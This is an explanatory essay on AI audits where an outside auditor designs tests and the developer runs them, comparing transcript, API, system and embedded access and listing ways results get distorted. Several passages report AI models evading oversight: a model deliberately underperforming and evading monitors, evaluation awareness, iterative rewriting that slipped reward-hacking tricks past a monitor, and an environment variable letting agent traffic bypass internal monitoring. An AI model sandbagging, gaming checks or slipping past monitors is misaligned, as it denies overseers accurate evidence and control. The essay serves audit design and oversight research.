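# AI audits in which the developer runs the auditor's tests

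## What it means for a developer to run an auditor's tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI audit roughly as a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by a qualified party to establish whether the company's claims are accurate or whether it meets some standard. Many audits include behavioural tests, in which someone puts a model in a situation and observes what it does. In a developer-run audit, an outside auditor writes those tests and the developer, the company that built the model, runs them in its own environment. The auditor draws its conclusions from records of the runs and never queries the model directly.

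This arrangement falls between two more familiar ones. In one, the developer writes and runs the tests itself. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complaining at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". In the other, an outsider writes and runs the tests, as when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models (Anthropic, 2025).

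In a developer-run audit, people outside the company design and mark the tests, and the developer runs them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls the two halves design authority (deciding what to test and how) and infrastructure authority (controlling the computers, data and model access needed for the test). The work can also be split this way when no developer is involved. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and the exercise's lead ran them.

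### The basic vocabulary

A scenario is one test case. It consists of the prompt or task, any tools and simulated environment the model gets, and the rule for scoring what the model does. A transcript is the record of one run. It contains the inputs, the outputs, the model's tool calls and, if the developer discloses it, the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training. Developers save many of them, and two checkpoints of "the same" model can behave differently. The configuration is everything around the model that affects a run: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), filters, tools, sampling settings and compute limits. For agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, much of the configuration is the harness, the software that passes the model its inputs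 and carries out its tool calls. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the harness as part of what an evaluator tests, because a restrictive harness can keep a capable model from performing well.

An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's machines and receive answers. Evaluators classify access by how much it reveals, and Brundage and colleagues give the usual definitions. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's insides, such as its chain of thought or the raw numerical scores it uses to pick the next word. White-box access reveals everything, including the architecture, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces.

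Transcript-only access doesn't fit on this scale. An auditor who has only transcripts can't question the model, which even a black-box evaluator can do. But the transcripts may include the chain of thought, which counts as grey-box material, so the auditor in a developer-run audit may see more than an ordinary API customer does.

### One scenario from start to finish

This running example uses an invented audit. A developer has built an office agent that handles a company's payments, and an auditor wants to know how often the agent behaves harmfully. The auditor writes 200 scenarios, and the developer runs each one once. In every run, the agent has a 5% chance of behaving harmfully, independently of the other runs. Nobody in the example knows that figure, which the audit is meant to estimate.

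The expected number of failures is 200 × 0.05 = 10. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. A faultless audit would find between 4 and 16 failures about 97% of the time. About one faultless audit in 28,500 would find none, since 0.95²⁰⁰ is roughly 0.000035.

In scenario 57, a supplier emails that its bank details have changed and asks for payment of an invoice to the new account. The agent's instructions require human approval before it pays any changed account, and the run counts as a failure if the agent sends the money without asking. The scenario then goes through seven steps. The auditor does not see the middle ones as they happen, which leaves room for error, selection and deceit.

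1. The auditor writes the scenario. It controls everything here: the wording of the email, the simulated mailbox and payment tool, the line between pass and fail.

2. The auditor sends the scenario to the developer. It knows what it sent. It has only the developer's word for who reads the material and what they do with it.

3. The developer picks a checkpoint and a configuration. The two sides may have settled both in a run protocol, the written agreement on which model the developer runs, how, how often, and what it must return. But the developer's staff load the model, and the auditor sees at most a version name and a list of settings. A product name alone settles little. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it both the final checkpoint and a version labelled "railfree", as METR (2026) disclosed. Settings can matter as much as the version. OpenAI's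 *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on simulated computer networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59%.

4. The developer runs the scenario. The agent reads the email, looks up the invoice and does something about it, all on the developer's machines. If the simulated payment tool crashes halfway through, the developer's engineers decide whether to start again, unless the protocol has decided for them.

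5. The developer records the run and returns a transcript. This is the auditor's first direct sight of anything the agent did, and what it sees is a file. The developer controls what the logging software captures, whether the chain of thought stays in, and what its staff remove as confidential.

6. The auditor scores the run. It looks for the payment in the transcript and checks whether a request for approval came first. It controls this step only if it has the transcript and not just a score from the developer. Anthropic gave an early illustration of the difference after running BBQ, a test for social bias, on its own models. Some of them got a bias score of 0, which looked like progress until a colleague who had helped to create BBQ asked whether they were answering the questions at all. They weren't.

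7. The auditor reports. It writes the findings, though the developer may have a say in whether they appear. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside testers to get written approval before they publish.

### Testing behaviour and reviewing a method

A developer-run audit measures the agent's behaviour, for example in how many of 200 test situations it did harm. People can easily confuse this with a review of the developer's method, because the developer runs the tests in both. In a method review, the developer has also designed the tests, and the outsider judges whether the design and the reasoning are sound.

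OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in 2025 shows what such a review looks like. Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model like this one, so the worry was that somebody would train it further for harmful ends. OpenAI first did that training itself to estimate the worst case. Over several weeks, it then gave outside assessors the records of its test runs and details of its approach. METR (2025), one of those assessors, made 17 recommendations within a scope that OpenAI had deliberately kept narrow, and OpenAI says that the assessors' feedback changed the final training process. A good reviewer can discover in this way that a test measures the wrong thing. But Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the industry's own association, concedes that methodology review misses implementation errors and faults that appear only when the tests run.

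The Forum separates "confirmation", which examines the developer's own assessment, from "robustness" work, in which outsiders apply their own methods. A developer-run audit is designed as robustness work, but the Forum also says that such work typically needs more extensive hands-on interaction with the model, and the auditor here has none. The auditor therefore does both what Brundage and colleagues call evaluation, which measures a property, and what they call verification, which confirms that a particular claim is true. It evaluates the agent when it scores, say, 200 transcripts, and it verifies a claim by the developer when it checks that the transcripts came from the agent and settings the developer named. For the verification, it needs much the same documents as a method reviewer.

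### Why hand over the running

Developers have several reasons to keep execution in-house, and they are of unequal strength.

The most obvious reason for a developer to run the auditor's tests is to protect the weights, since whoever steals them has the model. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, and it lists weights and training data among the things to protect. This is a good argument against giving an auditor the weights, but a weak one against API access, which leaves the weights with the developer. A better argument is the need to protect trade secrets around the model. The Forum notes that an outsider may be unable to repeat a test fully if doing so would reveal proprietary techniques, or if the test depends on infrastructure that the company can't share securely.

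Hazardous content is a more serious reason. Testing for biological or cyber misuse often requires a version of the model with fewer safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model can do. OpenAI has given outsiders such versions under security controls, so it can be done, but each organisation with access is another target for attackers. METR (2026) says it maintains strong network isolation, information barriers and monitoring for signs of attack because it handles non-public models and confidential data. A small university group may have none of these protections, so a developer-run audit may be its only practical way to test the model.

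Commercial secrecy is one reason for a developer to run the tests on unreleased models itself. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published class the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work that a tester produces by using them. A developer that runs the scenarios itself can decide which outputs to share. But METR's experience in producing its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) suggests that developers prefer this arrangement more than they need it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The terms favored the companies, which could redact non-public information and could withdraw silently at any point before they approved its use.

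The strongest reason for a developer to run an auditor's tests is probably that the tests need special infrastructure. OpenAI says it ran the gpt-oss experiments itself because they required equipment and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have, and it hopes to use the same approach elsewhere when an outsider can't practically run the tests. Cost is an easier problem to solve. Long agent runs are expensive, but a developer that wants outsiders to do them can pay the outsiders or give them free use of its API, as OpenAI does for some of its assessors.

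Having the developer run the tests appeals to auditors because it gives them evidence about systems that they couldn't host, afford or secure. Official statistics provide a precedent, which OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, describes in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. At the US government's research data centres, a researcher enters a secure building, writes an analysis of sensitive data, submits the code and leaves without the results. If the project passes review, an employee runs the code and sends the researcher the results. OpenMined objects that having the owner run an auditor's query restricts the auditor's ability to create and verify its own results. AI audits add a further difficulty, because the developer has a large stake in the number of failures, whereas a statistics office rarely cares how a researcher's analysis comes out.

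Adan and colleagues offer some evidence that auditors give up some independence when the developer runs their tests. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled only the design were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than it seems, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests.

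### The auditor's own secret

The auditor also has reason to keep its scenarios private, because a model trained on them or on close variants may pass from memory. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming. The problem is manageable under API access. The developer's servers receive the prompts, but the company can agree not to keep them, and OpenAI lists "zero-data retention" among the things it has provided to outside testers.

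Such a promise is worth much less when the developer runs the tests. Its staff have to load scenario 57, so they can see the supplier's email and the fake payment tool before the agent does anything. OpenMined's proposed alternative has the same problem. The auditor writes its code against mock data, but the owner approves the code before it runs on the real system, and has to read it to do so responsibly.

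Each side would like the other to disclose first, and in a developer-run audit the auditor does. The auditor can withhold the scoring rule and send only what the agent needs, but anyone who reads a test email about changed bank details can guess what counts as a failure. The scenarios are also hard to reuse. When it's time to test the developer's next model, the auditor must assume that the developer knows all 200 scenarios, and either write new ones or accept that a better score may reflect familiarity with the test.

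## Choosing between transcripts, API access and system access

Once an auditor has shown a developer all 200 payment scenarios, the disclosure can't be undone. How much that matters depends on what the auditor hopes to conclude. The auditor needs little more than the records to show that the agent sent money to a fraudster in ten recorded runs. Showing that the agent customers use today is safe requires much more, and extra transcripts won't be enough.

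### Four arrangements

Besides transcripts and API access, an auditor may get system access, which lets it examine or operate parts of the developer's systems, such as model internals, logs, code or test infrastructure. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of employees. They can question engineers, sit in on meetings and pursue leads that nobody foresaw when drafting the terms.

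API access is the usual arrangement. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only black-box API access as of December 2025, and a few had early or privileged access. Embedded assessment is the newest arrangement, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026.

Auditors who work inside a developer can still lack something that API access provides, the ability to query the model. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, worked inside OpenAI to investigate its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved.

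### Five claims an audit may need to support

The entries in this table are inferences from what an auditor can see and do under each arrangement.

| Claim | Transcript-only | API access | System access | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model did X in these runs | Yes, if the records are genuine | Yes: the auditor made the records itself | Yes: the auditor can also check records against logs | As for system access |
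| The model can do X under strong effort | Only if X turns up; its absence means little | Partly: the auditor can keep trying new inputs | Better: it can also remove safeguards, retrain the model or look inside it | Better still, if staff help and the evaluators get enough computing power |
| The tested model is the deployed one | No: the auditor has only the developer's word | Partly: it can compare answers with those of the public product | Yes for the day of the check, if it sees the deployment settings | Yes over time, if the evaluators stay |
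| The developer withheld no unfavourable runs | No: the auditor can't see what is missing | Yes for the auditor's own runs, no for the developer's | Partly: logs and computing records may expose gaps | Partly: staff may also contradict the logs |
| Internal safeguards work | No, beyond the runs returned | Partly: it can attack the safeguards around the API, but not those inside the company | Yes for the safeguards it can test | Yes for more of them, and for how staff respond to alarms |

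Transcripts are most convincing when they record something the developer would rather not publish. If the developer returns a transcript in which the agent pays a fraudster, the auditor has little reason to doubt it, because a company that wanted to deceive is unlikely to invent its own failure. That reasoning doesn't apply to a transcript in which the agent behaves well. When the developer wants to advertise an ability, such as finding serious bugs in software, the incentive reverses, and the transcripts that show success need closer checking.

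Plain API access prevents the developer from withholding runs of the auditor's tests, because the auditor sends the 200 scenarios itself and keeps every answer. But the developer may also have run thousands of its own tests and published only the flattering ones, and the auditor can't see the rest through the API.

The claim about the deployed model is hard to verify even for an auditor with good access, because the checkpoint is only part of what customers use. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which a developer enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to a different model, and the behaviour changes although the checkpoint hasn't. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an accurate audit of a developer's best-behaved system can still mislead readers about the company. The developer may also have research models, previews for partners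 and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

### Why querying a model is not enough

Most of the published argument about access concerns access beyond an API. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) begins with the point that there are far too many possible inputs for anybody to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A finite set of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't, without further assumptions, prove that none does.

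Suppose the payment agent handles almost every email correctly but always pays when an email uses one particular kind of wording, which makes up one in a thousand of the wordings the auditor might choose. If the auditor tests 200 wordings chosen at random, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The auditor would probably report a clean result, but a fraudster who found the wording could use it every time.

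An auditor with white-box access has better ways to search for failures. It can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would push the output towards failure, and use them to choose inputs instead of guessing. It can alter the model's internal activity directly. It can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a harmful ability the developer trained away comes back. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

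They also give an example of how white-box access can support a claim that something does not happen. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. With access to the internals, the auditor can test whether a classifier can use the model's internal activity to tell users who said they were conservative from users who said they were liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to that information.

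Casper and colleagues distinguish all this from outside-the-box access, which covers the model's history and surroundings: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Neither kind includes the other. An auditor could hold the weights without knowing which filters the developer puts in front of the model, or read every internal report without being able to query the model. For the payment agent, white-box methods might show whether the model internally registers changed bank details as suspicious, but the auditor would need the training data to discover that engineers had trained it on thousands of emails almost identical to scenario 57.

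The argument against relying on queries alone is sound, but it doesn't show that auditors can establish much through white-box access alone. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, especially against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. They describe methods for reading a model's internals as imperfect and hard to scale. They call deeper access necessary for rigour but not sufficient.

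Later developments have strengthened their case. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for white-box access because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model Astra, when prompted to, can deliberately underperform and evade monitors designed to catch this. If such a model fails a dangerous task, the auditor can't tell from the outputs whether it lacks the ability or is underperforming on purpose.

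### Why transcripts are weaker still

Transcript-only access gives the auditor less than the black-box access that Casper and colleagues call insufficient, because the developer queries the model. Under their definitions, a returned transcript is closest to outside-the-box information because it is the developer's record of an internal test, although the auditor designed that test.

An auditor who has only transcripts can't run follow-up tests without the developer. Suppose the agent's reasoning in the transcript of scenario 57 mentions that the supplier is a long-standing one, and the auditor wants to know whether the agent would have paid a new supplier. An auditor with API access can find out in a minute, but one with only transcripts has to write another scenario and ask the developer to run it, and the developer may take a month or refuse.

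An auditor who gets only one batch of transcripts also needs many more runs to find out which details of a scenario cause a failure. Suppose each of the 200 scenarios has ten details that might matter, such as the tone of the email or the size of the invoice. With API access, the auditor can run all 200, find about ten failures, and rerun each of those with one detail changed at a time, which takes about 10 × 10 = 100 further runs. With only one batch, the auditor has to order every variation in advance, which takes 200 × 10 = 2,000 further runs, mostly of scenarios that the agent handled correctly. Because the agent's behaviour varies by chance, each test may need repeating, which increases both figures but leaves the ratio at about twenty to one.

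The auditor's biggest loss is probably adaptive search, in which each attempt builds on the last. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested the monitoring it uses to catch models gaming their training tasks. Anthropic concluded that the monitoring withstood one-shot attempts to disguise the gaming. But when Anthropic let a model rewrite its tricks repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, around 40% of the tested tricks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers that set-up unrealistically adversarial, and it tested a monitor rather than an office agent. Still, a single batch of scenarios is a one-shot test, and a system that passes it may fail against someone who can keep trying.

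A run protocol can restore some of this by allowing several rounds. But with each new round, the developer also learns what the auditor suspects. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

A developer-run audit could examine a model more deeply than API access allows. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement like OpenMined's, in which the auditor tries out code on a mock version of the model and then submits it to the developer. That code could fine-tune the model or examine its internals, which an ordinary API customer usually can't do, and the results would be more informative than chat records. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model and returned everything.

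### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. They borrow the idea from other industries, where an auditor may offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own estimates, which they call very uncertain, and they gave the readiness dates in January 2026.

| Level | Access and methods | Can detect | Can't detect | Cost and readiness |
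|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. API access to several checkpoints, with chain of thought and the option to switch safety filters off; some internal documents. The auditor runs private tests, briefly attacks the system and interviews key staff. | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take sophisticated effort to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; feasible now |
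| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, safety documents. The auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, looks for deliberate underperformance and checks that audited and deployed models match. | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026, with investment |
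| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision. The auditor monitors models and computing use continuously and reviews major decisions as they happen. | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentations | Extremely sophisticated deception; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
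| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs and selective disclosure | Evasion techniques that the designers didn't know about; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

The important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because an auditor below AAL-3 can find mistakes but is unlikely to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and that AAL-2 auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They don't expect a very sceptical party to rely on even an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

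An AAL-2 auditor, who repeats a sample of the developer's tests and reads some of its logs, can catch a company that reported only its favourable results and made little effort to hide the others. If the company carefully conceals the withheld runs, only AAL-4 is described as able to detect the selective disclosure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so the dates for reaching those levels are hopes that depend on investment.

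### Where a transcript-only audit falls

Brundage and colleagues don't place transcript-only audits on their scale. Such an audit would presumably fall below AAL-1 in its testing, however good its scenarios are.

A generous run protocol can match much of the AAL-1 list. The developer could run the scenarios on several checkpoints, return the chain of thought, and repeat the runs with safety filters off. It could also supply an organisation chart and let the auditor interview staff. The remaining difference is who sends the queries. An AAL-1 auditor trusts the company about many things, such as how it trained the model, but observes the model's answers directly, while a transcript-only auditor has to trust the company about the answers as well. An AAL-1 audit already can't detect intentional concealment, and a transcript-only audit increases what the developer could conceal.

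Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, in which outsiders assessed the company's own risk assessment, among the first AAL-1 audits, so they evidently think AAL-1 involves more than a fresh set of API tests. A transcript-only audit with unusually good documents and interviews might therefore deserve the AAL-1 label for its conclusions about the developer's reasoning. The accuracy of its failure rate for the payment agent would still depend on the developer's honesty and care. A fair report would grade the two conclusions separately.

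### Working inside the company

One argument for embedded assessments is that some risks can't be measured by testing a finished model. Developers increasingly use their most capable models internally, to write code, run experiments and help train other models. Charnock and colleagues argue that the danger from this use depends on permissions, monitoring and staff decisions, which an outsider can't examine through an API.

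Their best evidence comes from METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) could let an agent's traffic bypass most of the monitoring. The monitoring also missed calls to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, and basic jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its instructions) reliably worked on the monitors. METR called the environment-variable flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside auditor could hardly have written a scenario to test for it.

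Timing is another reason for auditors to work inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, while the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument about timing still holds, because even a perfect test of the final checkpoint can't prevent harm that an earlier checkpoint has already done.

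Charnock and colleagues also value how easily an evaluator who works beside the staff can compare documents with what people actually do, request missing records and test a proposed fix. If an incident occurs later, the evaluator already knows the systems and has a contract in place.

Developers' first objection is security, and both remote and on-site access carry risks. Remote access to a model's internals requires login details that attackers can steal. On site, the developer can issue its own devices, escort visitors and keep sensitive work in locked rooms. But visitors also overhear conversations, and employees may tell them things that they wouldn't put in a document. Charnock and colleagues suggest narrow permissions, checks on what leaves the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They observe that an evaluator subject to a waiting period may be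 less of a risk than an employee who can move to a competitor directly.

The legal objection is harder to answer, because a court can compel a company to hand over an outsider's findings. Capital One, for example, had to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, companies that agree to them take on risks that more secretive companies avoid. Charnock and colleagues propose rules for redaction and disclosure but accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide no assurance.

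System access requires the developer to vet, equip and supervise the evaluators, and the evaluators, of whom there are few, to leave other work. Standard contracts and a single liaison at the company would reduce this burden. Charnock and colleagues judge that the benefits substantially outweigh it. This is plausible for internal monitoring, where a single evaluator found several flaws in three weeks. It is less clear for a question like the payment agent's failure rate, which an auditor with an API key could answer remotely.

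They also mention that early pilots could start more cheaply, with tests that evaluators supply and developers run on their own checkpoints, as a first step towards letting evaluators inspect training directly. But they add that a developer can offer checkpoints over an API at relatively little cost, just as it does with its public models. A developer that will return only transcripts should therefore have a reason other than cost.

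### Access is not evidence

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the obvious objection in its title and discusses how to make sure that the results of this new access are useful.

The objection is right. A test supports a claim only if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false. An evaluator who writes 200 good scenarios and marks the transcripts learns more about the payment agent than one who spends a month at the developer's office and never attacks the agent. The month on site may even do harm if the public takes it as approval. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that weak audits can create false trust in a company and shield it from proper scrutiny.

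More access can also make results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, a Stanford AI evaluation researcher and co-author of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, described the problem in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). She said that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system, and then to many interacting agents, adds sources of variation at each step, and she called the result "a mess". Embedded evaluators study these larger systems.

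Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a sensible remedy in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Apollo warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developers, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose the nature of their access. A transcript-only auditor should meet the same conditions, since its readers have even less information for judging its findings.

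### A rule for choosing

The auditor should begin with the exact claim it wants to support, then ask what the developer would gain if people wrongly believed it. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that their lower levels may be enough where errors in the audit would be less severe, and that higher levels suit cases where the company has strong incentives to cut corners. Using the table of claims, the auditor should then choose the least demanding arrangement in which it would probably find out if the claim were false, assuming that the developer tries as hard to hide this as its incentives suggest.

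Transcripts may be enough for a research project on how an older agent fails, because the developer gains little from a low failure count and the main danger is a careless mistake. If a large customer will sign a contract only if the agent fails in fewer than 2% of the scenarios, the developer has a strong reason to leave out a few failed runs, so the auditor should send the scenarios itself through an API. If the customer also needs to know that it will receive the agent that passed, the auditor needs the deployment settings and some way to check them again later. Testing claims about monitoring inside the company requires people who can attack the live system, which at present means an embedded assessment.

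If the developer refuses the access that the rule requires, the auditor can narrow the claim, for example from "the agent fails in 5% of cases" to "the developer returned 200 transcripts, and the agent failed in ten of them". The auditor should also ask why the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. A small developer can justify a refusal if it has no secure way to host outsiders, but a developer that sells API access to the same model to thousands of customers would struggle to justify denying it to an auditor.

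## Where results can be distorted between scenario and transcript

Even if the auditor claims only that the payment agent failed in ten of the 200 returned transcripts, the auditor still doesn't know how the developer produced those transcripts. The developer may have run each scenario once and sent everything, or it may have run the whole set several times, used another version of the agent, or rewritten the files.

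### Error, selection and fabrication

In an honest error, the developer reports what it believes it did, but something went wrong, such as a tool crashing, someone loading an old settings file, or the logging software losing half a run. In selective reporting, every record is genuine, but the developer chose which records to keep based on their results. In fabrication, a record describes something that didn't happen, such as a request for approval that the agent never made.

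An auditor should probably worry more about selection than fabrication, because a company can select without lying. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied statistical models that make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular applicant. A company can therefore train many models and keep one that gives the answer it wants, which Chou and colleagues call soft manipulation. In hard manipulation, the company edits the model's parameters directly. On four standard datasets, such edits could reverse all but one of the individual decisions while keeping a standard measure of the model's error within 1% of the original's.

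An auditor who received the training data and code would discover the edits but miss soft manipulation, because the disclosed code and data do produce the chosen model. To detect soft manipulation, the auditor would need a plan for the search that the company had registered in advance. Chou and colleagues reached these conclusions by reasoning and didn't test them on real auditors, and their models were far simpler than an office agent. The same reasoning still applies to office agents. A developer that runs the 200 scenarios on six checkpoints and submits the best-behaved one has made no false statement, as long as it names that checkpoint correctly.

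Selection can also happen without anyone intending to deceive. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines "AI scientist" systems, which design, run and write up experiments with little human help. If such a system repeatedly sees test results and favours whatever scored well, it reports selectively. If a developer lets an agent manage the auditor's runs and tells it to produce a clean set of results, the agent could select among them without any employee knowing.

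The same act can fall under any of the three headings. A developer may run the wrong checkpoint because an engineer picked the wrong file, because that checkpoint did best in a trial, or because the company wants to pass it off as a different one. The transcripts may look identical in each case, so an auditor can often show that a result is wrong long before it can establish the cause.

### Eight distortions, in the order in which they can arise

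This table assumes that the auditor receives transcripts and nothing else.

| What the developer does | Trace it leaves | Could the auditor see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains or tunes the agent on scenarios it has seen | The agent does better on these scenarios than on fresh ones of the same kind | Not from one batch |
| Runs another checkpoint or configuration | Version names or settings that don't match; answers unlike those of the public product | Only if the records include such details and the developer filled them in truthfully |
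| Adds instructions or filters | Extra text in the system prompt; blank or stock replies | Instructions, yes, if the full prompt comes back; filters, only by their effects |
| Gives the agent too little time, tooling or effort | Runs that stop at a limit, tool errors, early surrender | Often, if the transcripts are complete |
| Repeats runs and keeps the best | Extra runs in the developer's logs and computing records | Rarely |
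| Drops runs as "technical failures" | Missing scenarios | Yes, by counting, but not whether the excuse is true |
| Shortens, summarises or edits records | Gaps between steps; actions that don't fit what came before | Shortening, usually; careful editing, rarely |
| Changes the scoring | Scores that don't fit the transcripts | Yes, if it can score the transcripts itself |

### Before the agent reads the email

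Training on material close to a test can greatly improve a model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely resembles the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The change brought limited benefits on other tasks. Similarly, an agent trained on thousands of emails about changed bank details might pass all 200 scenarios and still fall for a fake invoice from a new supplier.

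*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could also train a model to underperform on specific test tasks, which would hide a dangerous ability. In either case, every transcript is genuine. A model can also become familiar with the scenarios by accident, if someone saves them in a folder from which the company later draws training data.

The choice of checkpoint can affect results even when every candidate is good enough to consider releasing. Singh and colleagues, some of whom worked at Cohere, entered two versions of one Cohere model in the Arena. Both were serious candidates for release, and each was slightly better on different tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Some of that gap was probably luck, but a developer choosing between near-equal candidates can clearly influence its result. The Arena also did not guarantee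 that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public.

Differences in configuration are easier to trace if someone recorded the settings, but developers often don't publish them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the reports lacked at least one basic setting that a reader would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model and test, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. An auditor with a contract can ask for the settings, which the developer's ordinary reports may not contain.

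Extra instructions distort the results only if customers don't get them. If the developer adds "treat any change of bank details as suspicious" to the agent's system prompt for the test and ships the product without it, the audit tests an agent that no customer will use. A filter is harder to spot because it may act before the agent sees anything. If it deletes suspicious supplier emails, the agent never faces the fraud in scenario 57, and the transcript shows only that the agent did nothing wrong. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, ran into this problem across twelve models. Its measure of silent filtering by the companies hosting them ranged from 0 to 78.6%, which made it hard to tell how much of the good behaviour came from the models themselves.

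The developer's last decision before the run is how much effort to allow the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that changing the harness (also called the scaffold) changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also found that some companies hosting open models cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertise, so an evaluator can restrict a model's answers without knowing it.

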